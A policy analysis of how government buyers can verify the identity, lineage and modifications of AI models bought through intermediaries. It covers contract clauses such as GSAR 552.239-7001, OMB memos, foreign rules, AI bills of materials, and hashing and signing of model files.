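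These rules address what Aksoy did and what GAO found, because buying from the original manufacturer protects against dishonest resellers. They would not have stopped Bradken or Sapa, even if they had covered metal, because those companies were manufacturers that falsified their own tests. The rules also did not end the trade in counterfeits. Aksoy kept selling them for years after the department adopted the first clause in 2014, although the court records don't show which of his buyers' contracts contained it.

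Agencies could copy part of this approach for AI by requiring an intermediary to get its base model from the developer or an authorised host, and to keep records that trace the model back to that source. An intermediary that couldn't do this would have to test the model at its own expense.

The electronics rules treat an undisclosed alteration as a sign of a fake, but agencies often pay an integrator to alter a model. In the hypothetical document assistant case, the integrator fine-tuned Model A at the agency's request. A record that the model came from the right developer would not show how well that work was done, or whether there was a second, undeclared round of fine-tuning. The record would also have to list each change.

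### Inspecting a model compared with inspecting metal

An AI system is easier to retest than steel or aluminium. A strength test destroys the sample, so NASA couldn't test every part it meant to launch. An agency can put the same thousand questions to an assistant repeatedly without damaging it, usually for little money. Writing good questions and marking the answers takes skilled staff, but an agency with such staff can run the test itself, so it has less excuse than NASA had for relying on the seller's results.

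A hosted model can change after an agency tests it. The steel in a submarine's hull stays the same, so the Navy could examine the records and assess the danger decades later. NASA tested aluminium from a 2007 order years after delivery and found that it failed, although Sapa's certificate showed passing results. By then nobody could recover the original computer data, but the metal was still there. When a host replaces the model behind an endpoint, the agency has nothing left to examine unless someone kept the old version. Copies that the developer cannot alter, such as the Defense Department's copies of Claude, are more like metal in this respect.

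A sample of answers is also weaker evidence than a sample of steel. A foundry makes all the pieces in a batch from the same material and treats them the same way, so one piece is a fair guide to the others, and the test measures the property the buyer cares about. Sapa's production was inconsistent, but there is still a physical reason to expect the pieces to be alike. There is no such reason to expect a model to be equally reliable on different subjects. An assistant that correctly summarises 1,000 benefit claims may still invent a court ruling when asked about immigration law, and testing it on another 1,000 benefit claims won't reveal that problem.

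Correct answers are also weak evidence of which model produced them. Two models may summarise a simple letter well, just as GAO's suspect parts took solder like real ones. Testing whether the assistant does its job is useful, but the agency needs other tests to find out whether it received the model it ordered.

The seller may also behave differently during a test. Sapa's technicians had to slow a machine by hand before an audit. An integrator that knew which account the agency used for testing could automate the deception by programming its router to send that account's requests to Model A and everyone else's to a cheaper model. GAO avoided a similar problem by posing as an ordinary customer. An agency can do the same by mixing its test questions into normal work, from several accounts, without telling the integrator when.

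### Secrecy is not fraud

A seller can be opaque without committing fraud. Thomas and the staff at Sapa knew that metal had failed and recorded that it had passed. Aksoy knew that his goods were counterfeit and sold them as genuine. A developer makes no false statement by keeping its weights and training data secret. A reseller is being honest if it tells the agency that it doesn't know which model is inside a product. An integrator may even replace the model without telling anyone if its contract allows that. The agency may have good reason to refuse such terms, but it shouldn't suspect a seller of fraud for offering them.

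Secrecy can still make fraud easier to hide. Sapa showed its customers certificates and kept the altered forms in its own filing cabinet. For an AI system, the nearest equivalents to those forms are the full record of test answers and the host's log of which model answered each request. An agency that receives only a summary can't check it against these records, just as Sapa's customers couldn't check the certificates against the forms.

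These cases are also a biased sample, since they include only fraud that was caught. They don't show how common such fraud is in defence, let alone in AI. GAO warned that its own results, in which all 16 parts were bad, could not show how widespread counterfeiting was. It had mostly ordered obsolete parts or parts that could not exist, and had chosen from among the lowest-priced offers.

The sample probably over-represents clumsy fraud too. Coloured ink and duplicate serial numbers are easy to recognise once someone looks, and a more careful supplier would have avoided both. Sapa hid its computer alterations better, and continued making them for more than two years after NASA's subpoena arrived.

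## What must sellers of AI disclose to the government?

An agency that buys AI can try to avoid the position of Sapa's customers by specifying in the contract which records the seller must hand over. The main American attempt at this is GSA's clause GSAR 552.239-7001, which took effect on 19 October 2026. The clause is chiefly meant to protect government data, so a buyer that wants to know which model it has must make do with duties that GSA mostly designed for other purposes.

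GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its own purchasing regulations for a whole category of contracts. The clause remains policy until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a formal rule after more public comment (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contracting officers must use it in new contracts and may add it to existing ones. GSA planned to add it to its Schedule contracts on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley (2026, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*). The clause does not cover contracts that agencies sign without GSA, including many signed by the Defense Department, by far the largest buyer of AI.

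GSA circulated an early version in January, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). It then published two full drafts, on 6 March and 17 June, and the final text in late September. The table compares the last three versions. The March column comes from GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the June column mostly from Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, and the last column from Wiley, Will and Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*.

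| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Any AI the contractor provides or uses in the work | Language models that process government data, except in common commercial products or where incidental | Products bought by the government in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Other firms bound | Any "service provider", even one that is not a subcontractor | Firms in four defined roles, each with its own clause | Subcontractors that do certain AI work and handle government data |
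| Foreign models | Banned, including foreign components | Contractors must "maximize" their use of American models | Rules on origin and foreign control, which contractors need not pass down for fully open models |
| Record of intermediate steps | Required, including each routing decision and the reason for it | A summary from input to output that the government can audit | Required as far as the system performs and records those steps |

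### When the clause applies

The final clause covers chatbots, AI agents, document tools and similar products if the model receives or produces government data, including the questions staff type and the answers they get. Otherwise the clause is "self-deleting", meaning it stays in the contract but has no effect.

The June draft exempted language models embedded in common commercial products such as word processors, but the final clause expressly covers document and productivity tools. This change helps buyers because an agency can easily overlook a model in its office software, as a defence contractor could have overlooked Claude in a Microsoft subscription.

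The later versions also leave buyers with less because they cover only language models, while the March draft covered every kind of AI. The final clause would not cover the system that struggled to tell types of dwelling apart in aerial photographs unless a language model were a material part of it, although the agency has just as much reason to ask who trained that system and on what.

The final clause also excludes AI that a contractor uses only internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. Pullin and colleagues thought the June draft might have covered a contractor that prepared its deliverables with another company's language model, if government data passed through that model. Under the final clause, a consultant can draft a report with its own AI tools and deliver it as a document without having to disclose this to the agency. An agency that wants disclosure has to require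 it in its own contract.

### A list of the models

Of the disclosure duties, the one in the March draft would most directly help a buyer identify a model. It required the contractor to "disclose all AI systems used in performance of this contract" within 30 days of the award, or sooner if the contracting officer asked.

The agency would have learned less from this list than it seems. In the hypothetical case of the document assistant, the reseller could have written "Model A" and left out the version. The only alterations GSA asked contractors to report in the list were modifications or configurations made to comply with a foreign or commercial set of rules. An integrator would have had to report adjusting Model A to satisfy a European regulator, but not quantising it or fine-tuning it a second time. The agency would also have received the list only after it had chosen its seller.

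Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes a broader duty in the June draft, which would have required the contractor to disclose all the language models and the firms filling each of the four roles in the supply chain.

GSA then removed the four roles, so June's duty can't have survived in the same words. Neither Will nor Zava mentions a general duty to list models when describing the final clause, so an agency would be unwise to count on one. It can ask bidders for the list, with exact version numbers and the name of the host, and refuse to consider a bid without it. Asking takes little effort, and the agency gets the list while it can still choose another seller.

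Contractors must also supply documents on request, but these may not describe the model the government receives. In March GSA asked for "existing commercial documentation", such as system cards, which are developers' reports on a model and its test results. A system card describes the model as the developer released it, so an integrator that has fine-tuned the model can promptly and honestly hand over the card without having tested its own version. According to Crowell & Moring, the June draft added that contractors need not disclose source code, weights or trade secrets. A seller can still state a model's name, version and list of changes without handing over the model itself. But some sellers may argue that their choice of base model is a trade secret, and a buyer should settle this before signing.

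### Which firms have to make promises

In March, a GSA clause made the contractor responsible for every firm that "directly or indirectly provides, operates, or licenses an AI system", whether or not that firm was a subcontractor. If the developer of Model A violated the clause, the reseller was responsible, even though three contracts separated them.

The June draft replaced this catch-all with four roles (developer, system operator, system integrator and service provider), each with its own flow-down clause. The definitions were useful to a buyer because they separated firms by what they could know. The integrator, for example, was the firm that adapts a model for a particular use, including through system prompts, retrieved documents and guardrails, so an agency would have known whom to ask about these. But the prime contractor had to work out which roles each of its vendors filled and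 persuade them all to sign. The chipmaker Nvidia, which also publishes AI models, objected that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

GSA largely sided with Nvidia. The final clause requires the prime contractor to pass the terms to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a language model processing government data. According to Wiley, a "subcontractor" is now any supplier, distributor or vendor in the chain that processes, transmits or handles that data.

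This makes sense for protecting data, because a firm that never handles the data can't leak it. It works much less well for checking a model's identity. In the document assistant case, the clause covers the integrator and the cloud host because both handle the agency's files. But if the host runs the model and keeps the developer away from the data, the developer doesn't appear to count as a subcontractor. Claude Gov worked much like this, since Anthropic couldn't read the Defense Department's prompts once it had handed over a model. Keeping data from the developer is good security, but it makes the clause less likely to bind the one firm that knows how the model was trained.

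A similar problem could arise if the first reseller buys its licence from a second, which passes on the order and never sees a document. Under the wording of the definition, the second reseller is not a subcontractor either, so nothing obliges it to pass the terms down to the integrator. The prime contractor would have to get the integrator's promise directly.

### Vetting, attestations and the 72-hour notice

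The prime contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause. It must use "best efforts" to vet and oversee its subcontractors. It must also show that it complied, using the flow-down terms, signed attestations from subcontractors and a record of its checks.

A "best efforts" duty requires a contractor to try hard, so a contractor can meet it and still be wrong. For the reseller of the document assistant, this might mean asking the integrator which model and version its software requests, asking the host to confirm this, and keeping both answers. If the host lied convincingly, the reseller would probably have met its duty and the agency would still have the wrong model. The record of checks would still be useful because the agency could see whether anyone had asked the host, which it could not learn from a certificate alone.

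The usefulness of an attestation depends on its wording. A subcontractor's signed statement that it complies with GSAR 552.239-7001 would not identify the model it runs. The agency would learn much more from a statement that the assistant sends every request to Model A, version 2, on a named host, with a list of the integrator's changes. If that statement were false, it would also be much easier to prove. The earlier defence cases suggest that it also matters who signs. The shipbuilders that bought Bradken's steel unknowingly passed on false claims, and a reseller that signs for an integrator's model is in much the same position.

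The contractor must tell the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. (GSA's drafts also contained a separate 72-hour deadline for security incidents.) Substituting a different model doesn't always violate the clause. If the integrator replaced Model A with a cheaper model that protected the data equally well, the substitution would breach the contract's description of the product, but the reseller could argue that there was no violation of the clause to report. Separate terms require notice of some changes, mainly those that make the model worse or weaken its safeguards. A buyer that wants to hear about every substitution should make the named model and version a term of the order, with its own deadline for reporting a breach.

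The contractor must also provide guidance, documentation and technical help when compliance depends on how someone configures the model. An agency could use this duty to ask which filters are on and what happens when staff change a setting.

### The record of steps and routing

The routing record comes closer than anything else in the clause to showing which model replied. A log of a router's choices would show whether each request went to Model A or a cheaper model.

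The March draft required the system to summarise its intermediate steps, show each "model routing decision" with the reason for it, and identify the documents it had retrieved, with links and excerpts. Using this record, an agency could have compared the share of requests that went to Model A with what it was paying for.

The final version is weaker. According to Zava, whose article advises private buyers to copy parts of the clause, it requires a summary of recorded actions, routing decisions, retrieval sources and any access by human reviewers, but only where the system performs and records those functions. The contractor must provide the summary through a documented interface that the agency's software can query. If the system lacks a required capability when the agency awards the contract, the contractor may use best efforts to build it and provide an alternative in the meantime. GSA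 also added a sensible warning that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

The words "performs and records" could allow an integrator to run a router, keep no log of the router's choices, and then say it has no record to summarise. An agency can prevent this by requiring the log in its order.

A log is also limited to the information available to the software that writes it. If the integrator's router sends a request to an endpoint called "Model A, latest", it can accurately record that name but may have no information about whether the host answered with version 2 or version 3, or with a quantised copy. The host's own log would be better evidence of which model it ran. Both firms may have a financial interest in what their logs show, so a match between the logs is reassuring only if the firms keep them separately.

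Zava suggests pulling one of these summaries during a pilot and checking what is missing. This is good advice for a government buyer, because gaps are far easier to fix before the full contract begins.

### Foreign and open models

The March draft banned foreign AI, including any component that a non-US entity had manufactured, developed or controlled. It defined American AI systems only as those "developed and produced in the United States", and did not explain how to decide whether a model built from many earlier models qualified. Companies objected strongly, partly because the ban covered open-source components and published research from abroad.

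However impractical, the ban would have forced contractors to investigate where their models came from. Suppose a firm in Virginia downloads a foreign open-weight model, fine-tunes it and sells it under an American-sounding name. The March draft would have prohibited the product because its base model was foreign, even though the firm and the fine-tuning were American.

In June, GSA replaced the ban with a duty to maximise the use of models that US companies develop, manage and operate, free of foreign control. It allowed "incidental" foreign components that created no security or control risk. A base model is hardly incidental, so the Virginia firm should still have had trouble complying, but a contractor could now argue that it had used American models as far as possible. The softer rule let agencies buy more products but made it less certain where each one came from.

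The final clause keeps requirements on origin and foreign control but treats open models differently according to how much of them the public can inspect:

- A fully open model has its architecture, weights, code and datasets, including those for training and testing, available to the public.
- An open-weight model has public weights, while its training code and data are not public.
- An open component is open-source software that anyone may use, study, change and redistribute.

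A contractor doesn't have to pass the foreign-control terms down to suppliers of fully open models or open components, but Will reports that this exception doesn't cover open-weight models.

The distinction matters because weights alone don't show what the developer trained the model on. With the data and code, an outside expert can look for material that might have made the model behave badly, and could in principle retrain the model and compare the results. But retraining a large model is very expensive, so most agencies would have to trust that the published data produced the published weights.

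Contractors have a fair complaint about the rule on open-weight models. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), a trade group for government contractors, told GSA in August that flow-down duties for developers of these models were unworkable. A developer that puts its weights online for anyone to download signs no subcontract with the firms that use them. The final definition of a subcontractor may have removed part of the problem, since a developer that only publishes weights handles no government data. The contractor is then left to establish the model's origin on its own, from the model file and whatever the developer has published about it.

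### What the White House requires agencies to ask

GSA wrote its March draft to carry out OMB memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, which OMB issued in April 2025 to replace the 2024 memo on responsible acquisition. The memo tells agencies to put certain terms into their AI contracts, to favour American AI, and to consider requiring contractors to disclose AI that the agency didn't expect them to use. It also tells agencies to require vendors to give notice before adding new AI features or components to a system. The memo binds only agencies, so these requirements apply to a seller only once an agency writes them into the seller's contract.

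M-26-04, a December 2025 memo on language models, sets out in more detail what sellers must disclose. OMB issued it to carry out President Trump's order that agencies buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles", which broadly means truthful and politically neutral ones. An agency must obtain at least the seller's acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; guidance for users; and a way to report bad answers. Agencies that need more detail can also request information about training, evaluations and the controls built into a product.

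That second group includes changes made by a seller that did not develop the model. For instance, an agency can ask an integrator to describe any filters or instructions it added. This is probably the most useful part of either memo for checking what an intermediary delivered, because it covers the integrator's own work, which the integrator can hardly claim not to know about. However, the agency has to ask, and OMB's purpose was to find out whether a change makes answers less neutral. An agency that copies the request word for word may learn about a filter that blocks political topics but not about a quantised copy of the model. OMB also cautioned agencies against demanding sensitive technical details such as weights.

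Most of the public argument over GSA's clause also concerned these principles. When GSA cut most of the references to them, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Contractors must still supply documents and testing methods related to the principles on request. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, praised the final clause for protecting government data better than the drafts had. These reactions don't show whether the clause would help an agency identify a model.

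### Rules for defence purchases

Congress sets many rules for military buying in its annual defence authorisation acts, as it did for counterfeit electronics in section 818. Two sections of the act for fiscal year 2026 deal directly with AI supply chains. In section 1513, Congress told the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, covering risks such as tampering and poisoned training data, and to include it in the rules for contractors. How much a seller must disclose depends on the contract terms the department writes.

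Section 1532 is more immediate. It excludes AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, from the department's systems, and restricts contractors from using it in their work for the department, subject to waivers. Anyone can download DeepSeek's open-weight models, fine-tune them and rename them, so a contractor that only searches its software for the word "DeepSeek" could miss them. To be sure it complies, the contractor has to know which base models are inside products that other firms built, as with the removal of Claude.

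### How other governments handle disclosure

Under Article 25 of the European Union's AI Act, a firm becomes the "provider" of a high-risk AI system, with the provider's legal duties, if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially or changes its purpose so that it becomes high-risk. High-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for public benefits. An integrator that sold the document assistant under its own brand for that use would have to produce the system's technical documentation itself rather than simply forward the developer's.

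The threshold is much higher for becoming the provider of the underlying general-purpose model. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that a modifier should generally count as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, fine-tuning would have to take more than 10²⁴. Training on an agency's documents would normally take a tiny fraction of that, so the original developer would remain the provider of the base model.

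Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical information to firms that build the models into their own products, though it exempts many free and open-source models. American integrators complain that they can't impose duties on developers, and Article 53 imposes some by law. But the required information describes the model's capabilities and limits, so it can't show that a host is actually running that model.

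The EU's model contract clauses for buying AI are voluntary. A public buyer can attach the full version to its contract for a high-risk system, or a lighter version for other systems. The full version includes many of the AI Act's requirements, such as technical documentation and record-keeping, so the buyer can enforce them itself under the contract.

British guidance calls for less disclosure. The Cabinet Office's Procurement Policy Note 017, from February 2025, gives departments optional questions for bidders about whether they used AI to write their bids and whether they would use it to deliver the service. A department that wants the base model's name and version has to ask for them separately.

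Australia's Digital Transformation Agency also publishes model clauses. Some require sellers that use AI while providing a service to tell the buying agency about that use. They address the kind of omission that embarrassed Deloitte and its client in 2025, which GSA's final clause mostly does not cover. The clauses apply only if the buying agency includes them in the contract.

### Can an integrator answer for the developer?

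Integrators object that all such rules ask them to vouch for facts that developers keep secret. In its August comments on the June draft, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued that contractors should be responsible only for what they control, and that they can't force a developer to reveal a model's intermediate steps. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Pullin and colleagues, who advise contractors, pointed out that some AI providers have no contract with the government and "may not even know they are supporting a federal contract".

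If the developer of Model A has signed nothing with the agency, the agency generally can't hold it to the contract, whatever it did. The agency can withhold payment from the reseller or end the reseller's contract, so releasing the reseller from responsibility for its suppliers would leave the agency with nobody to hold to the promise. The reseller also chose the integrator, which chose the model, and either could have picked a more open supplier or charged more for the risk. The same reasoning underlies the rules for counterfeit electronics, which make a contractor pay to replace parts it bought from an unapproved source.

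That reasoning works best when the intermediary has a real choice. A small integrator can't make one of the largest AI companies sign a special clause, and if every leading developer refuses, it can't switch to one that is more open. Making the integrator responsible anyway may drive honest firms out of the market and leave it to those that sign without checking. GSA seems to have accepted part of this argument when it settled on a best-efforts standard.

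The integrators' case is much weaker for facts about their own products. An integrator knows which endpoint its software calls, which version it requests, what examples it used for fine-tuning and what its standing instructions contain. It can certify all of these itself. It doesn't know whether the host served the version it requested, and it may not know what data the developer trained on. On those points it can pass on a statement from the host or the developer, naming the firm that made it, or say that it has none.

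An agency's disclosure form could have separate columns for what the seller knows first-hand, what another firm told it and what it doesn't know. GSA could fill some of the gaps by using its bargaining power in deals such as its OneGov agreement with Google to get statements about each model version, which every integrator and reseller could then attach to a bid. If a developer won't provide a statement, the agency would at least see that the information is missing before choosing a seller.

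## What can a bill of materials show about an AI system?

A bill of materials holds information similar to a seller's disclosure form, but in a fixed format. An agency's software can therefore search a hundred products at once for a particular component, so staff don't have to read a hundred forms. Software companies already make such lists, called SBOMs (software bills of materials). An AIBOM (AI bill of materials) also covers models and the data used to develop them.

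### What an SBOM is for

Programmers build most software from components that other people wrote, and those often contain further components. In December 2021 the public learned of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component that records events in Java programs. An organisation could depend on Log4j without having heard of it, because a supplier's supplier had included it. *Policy-driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub* (Novikov, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) explains that organisations with an SBOM could quickly look up whether their software contained a vulnerable version. The others had to search their programs or ask their suppliers, much as the Pentagon later had to ask contractors about Claude.

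Each component in a bill of materials has its own entry. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an entry for facenet-pytorch, version 2.5.3, which lists its licence and the identifier "pkg:pypi/facenet-pytorch@2.5.3". The identifier combines the public catalogue that distributes the component (PyPI, for Python code), its name and its version. A program can match this identifier against a database of known flaws.

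A component's version number matters a lot when checking it for flaws. In *Beyond Compliance*, Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026) looked up setuptools, a common Python component, in a database of software flaws. The search returned two flaws when they gave the exact version and six when they didn't, because the results then covered every version.

In 2021 the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration set seven minimum fields for a software bill of materials (SBOM): the supplier, the component's name, its version, other identifiers, which component includes which, who wrote the SBOM, and when. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies, including some from Australia, Japan and South Korea, replaced that list in July 2026 with the 17 fields in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*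 (2026). The additions include each component's licence, its hash (a short fingerprint of a file) and the SBOM author's digital signature.

CISA also now says that an author who leaves out required information should state whether it is unknown or withheld. An AI buyer could then distinguish a reseller that doesn't know which model its product uses from a developer that won't name its model.

Companies usually generate SBOMs with a tool. Some tools read the files where programmers declare the components their program needs, while others examine the finished program. The results can differ, so CISA asks authors to record the stage at which they made the SBOM.

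### How US policy changed

In May 2021 President Biden issued an executive order on cybersecurity that made SBOMs part of federal software buying. OMB's follow-up memo, M-22-18, focused on signed statements from suppliers. Before using certain software, an agency had to obtain a self-attestation from its producer on CISA's standard form. According to Crowell's *Software De-Simplified*, the form was a response to the 2020 SolarWinds attack and smaller attacks blamed on suppliers' insecure development practices. It covered how a company developed its software, so an agency could have a signed form and still not know what the product contained.

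OMB withdrew this requirement on 23 January 2026. Its director, Vought (2026), wrote in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* that the old policy had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes". Each agency must keep a complete inventory of its software and hardware and develop its own policies to match its risks. There is no new government-wide form, but agencies may keep using the old one and may require sellers to provide a current SBOM on request.

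For cloud platforms, Vought told agencies choosing this contract term to specify an SBOM of the "runtime production environment", meaning the software running when they ask. This is a good model for hosted AI, because a list the integrator wrote when it first built the document assistant may be out of date by the tenth month.

CISA's minimum fields for a software bill of materials (SBOM) don't create a legal duty to provide one. An American agency that wants an SBOM generally has to require it in the contract. In the European Union, the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation.

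### How accurate SBOMs are

Few public software projects publish an SBOM for practical use. Novikov and colleagues searched 26,823 code repositories, mostly popular ones, and found such files in 152, or about 0.6%. Commercial suppliers may give SBOMs to customers privately, so this figure is a poor guide to what a government could get by asking.

Bhuiyan and colleagues tested quality more directly by using GitHub's own tool to generate software bills of materials (SBOMs) for 10,000 popular projects on the code-sharing site. None of the SBOMs met the 2021 minimum, because none named the supplier of the main program or of its direct components. Most other fields were usually present.

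They then checked whether the lists were correct. For 600 projects in three languages, they used each language's own installation records to identify the components each project used, and compared these with the output of four tools. The table gives the tool that found the largest share of components in each language.

| Language | Tool | Real components that it listed | Listed components that were real |
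|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Microsoft | 66.4% | 44.4% |
| Java | Microsoft | 98.4% | 79.3% |
| JavaScript | GitHub | 86.7% | 88.2% |

Much AI software is written in Python. For Python, even this tool missed about a third of the components, and more than half of its entries were wrong.

Wang and colleagues found that SBOM tools also disagree with one another. They ran six tools on 3,287 projects in October 2024, and again with newer versions a year later, which produced 55,444 SBOMs. In the first round, the tools agreed on only about 8% to 13% of components on average, depending on the programming language. They gave the correct licence less than 20% of the time. The main problems remained in the second round.

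Both studies applied tools to public code from the outside. A seller that generates an SBOM while building its own product has better information and should do better, but the agency can't tell how much better from the document alone. *Poking Around in the Dark (2026)*, a paper on SBOM quality, points out that checking whether an SBOM's fields are complete can't show whether it lists every component.

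An SBOM is therefore more useful for finding a component than for ruling one out. If the list contains Log4j, the agency knows where to look. CISA says a recipient should be able to conclude that a flaw doesn't affect it if the flawed component isn't listed, but these results don't support that much confidence, at least for Python. A ban like the one on Claude is harder to verify because it requires proof that a component is absent.

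### What an AIBOM adds

An ordinary SBOM for the document assistant would list the code behind its web page and the software that searches the agency's files. The model might appear as one file among thousands. If the model runs on a host's machines, the SBOM might list only the code that contacts the model's endpoint. An AIBOM adds the model and its base model, the datasets, the fine-tuning steps, the evaluation results, and the licences for the models and data.

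The main government guidance comes from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), in which cybersecurity agencies from seven large democracies work with the European Commission. Its list, published in May, has 50 elements in seven groups, which cover the bill of materials itself, the whole system, the models, the datasets, the infrastructure, security, and performance. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes that the guidance is voluntary, unlike parallel duties under the EU's AI Act.

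The G7 list meets some of the agency's needs better than others. It has separate elements for a model's name, version, producer and hash, which help to identify the model. But lineage belongs in the model's description, along with capabilities and known limitations, so an integrator could fill in that element and still leave out the base model. The list has no dedicated element for the precision of the weights or for standing instructions. Filters can go under "security controls". The performance group covers security benchmarks and measures such as uptime, while the results of other safety tests would mostly be in a linked model card, which describes a model, its uses and its limits.

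Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, argue that a voluntary list of "minimum elements" doesn't set a minimum. Friedman led much of the US government's work on SBOMs. They propose a shorter list of 21 fields as a starting point, including a separate field for lineage. They admit that lineage may be hard to document for merged or heavily retrained models.

They also expect large gaps in information about training data, because many of the biggest commercial developers treat it as a trade secret. They would keep the training data field and mark missing information as a "known unknown".

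An AIBOM can use either of the two main SBOM formats. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, maintains SPDX. OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, maintains CycloneDX. CISA advises organisations to accept any widely used format that software can process, and names these two. They organise information about AI differently:

- SPDX added sections for AI models and datasets in version 3.0. It records relationships as separate entries, for example that a particular model was "trained on" a particular dataset.
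- CycloneDX, from version 1.5, can place a model card inside the model's own entry. A section called "pedigree" can list the models it came from.

SPDX and CycloneDX can both hold what the agency needs. An agency that accepts SPDX should ask for version 3.0 or later, because earlier versions have no dedicated fields for AI. Of the 620 SBOMs that Novikov and colleagues studied in 2025, 336 used SPDX and 284 used CycloneDX, but none used SPDX 3.0.

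### What public model pages contain

An integrator that starts from an open-weight model gets much of its information about the model from the page where the developer published it. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covers the 97,940 models, out of about 2.9 million, that had more than 100 downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The study used an OWASP tool to turn each model's page into an AIBOM and score its completeness. The average score was 54 out of 100, and the highest was 69.

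| Information | AIBOMs that contained it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 10% |
| A meaningful description | 0.2% |

Nearly every AIBOM had something in the description field, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. An agency that checked only for blank fields would have accepted almost all of them.

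Some of the gaps may come from the tool. It didn't find an intended use for any of the models, although model cards often include one. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that limits in how the tool extracts information may have affected the results. They didn't report how often pages name a base model, which a buyer checking lineage would most want to know.

Many of the 269 AIBOMs with the top score were for quantised or republished copies of well-known models, such as Meta's Llama. A copy can have excellent documentation, so a high score is not evidence that a model is the original.

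### A short AIBOM for the document assistant

In the hypothetical case, the integrator might give the agency the list below. The host runs the model, so the agency has no copy of its weights.

| Entry | What the integrator wrote | Can the agency check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Document assistant, release 1.0 | Yes, against the order |
| Author of the list | Integrator, 1 March, with a digital signature | Yes, with the integrator's public key |
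| Base model | Model A, version 2 | No, this rests on the integrator's word |
| Base model's training data | Withheld by the developer | No |
| Fine-tuning data | 8,000 agency documents, with a hash | Partly: it can confirm that these are its documents, but not that the integrator used only these |
| Fine-tuning steps | One round, completed on 10 February | No, this rests on the integrator's word |
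| Precision of the weights | 16 bits | No, this rests on the host's word |
| Hash of the running model | Unknown to the integrator | No, only the host has the files |
| Standing instructions | Full text attached | Partly: it can read the text, but not confirm that the software sends it |
| Filters | Developer's filter off, integrator's filter on | Partly, by sending requests that the filter should block |
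| Developer's safety tests | Link to the system card for version 2 | It can read the results, but they cover the model before fine-tuning |
| Integrator's tests | 460 of 500 questions answered correctly | Yes, by repeating the test |
| Licence | Link to the commercial terms | It can read the terms, but may need the developer to confirm that they cover this use |

The agency can check what it supplied, what it can read and what it can test by using the product. For nearly every entry about the weights, it depends on another firm. If the integrator delivered the weights as files, the agency could check several more of these entries, starting with the hash.

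### How hashes and signatures work

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 64 characters. The same input always gives the same result, but a tiny change gives one that looks unrelated. The result for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the result for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same result as a given file.

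Suppose that Model A is an open-weight model and the integrator installs it, unchanged, on the agency's own machines. The agency can check the file in four steps:

1. The developer runs SHA-256 on its file of weights and publishes the result.
2. The integrator delivers a file to the agency.
3. The agency runs SHA-256 on the file it received.
4. The agency compares its result with the one the developer published.

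Matching hashes are strong evidence that the agency has an exact copy of the developer's file. An ordinary server can hash a 140-gigabyte model in minutes, and the agency can repeat the check a year later to see whether the file has changed.

The published hash must come from the developer. If the integrator supplies both the file and the hash, a match proves only that the file hasn't changed since the integrator hashed it, and the file could still be the wrong model.

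A digital signature helps the agency confirm where a hash came from. The developer creates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. It hashes the file and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. The agency hashes its own copy and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches that hash. The test fails if someone has changed the file or signed it with another key. The agency must also check that the public key belongs to the developer, often through a certificate from an organisation it trusts.

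A model usually consists of many files, including pieces of the weights, settings and a vocabulary. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing them together. It hashes every file in the model's folder, puts the hashes in one list and signs the list, so a later check fails if anyone has replaced even one file. Nvidia began signing models in its catalogue in 2025, but buyers can't assume every developer signs its models.

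Some tools also sign the AIBOM itself. AIBoMGen, described by Erfan and colleagues, creates a signed AIBOM while a model is training and records hashes and details of the datasets and the computing environment. An integrator could use such a tool during fine-tuning, which would be better than writing the record from memory months later.

CISA explains that a valid signature assures the recipient that the SBOM arrived as its author created it, but that accuracy and completeness need other checks. Sapa, for example, could have put a valid digital signature on every one of its false certificates.

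### Why an altered model no longer matches

Fine-tuning changes weights, so the new file has a different hash. Quantisation also changes the hash, because it stores the weights as different numbers. Converting the file to another format can change the hash even if every weight stays the same.

A hash doesn't show how similar two files are. The agency's check against the developer's hash will fail whether the integrator fine-tuned Model A as agreed or delivered a completely different model. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to compare the models' weights.

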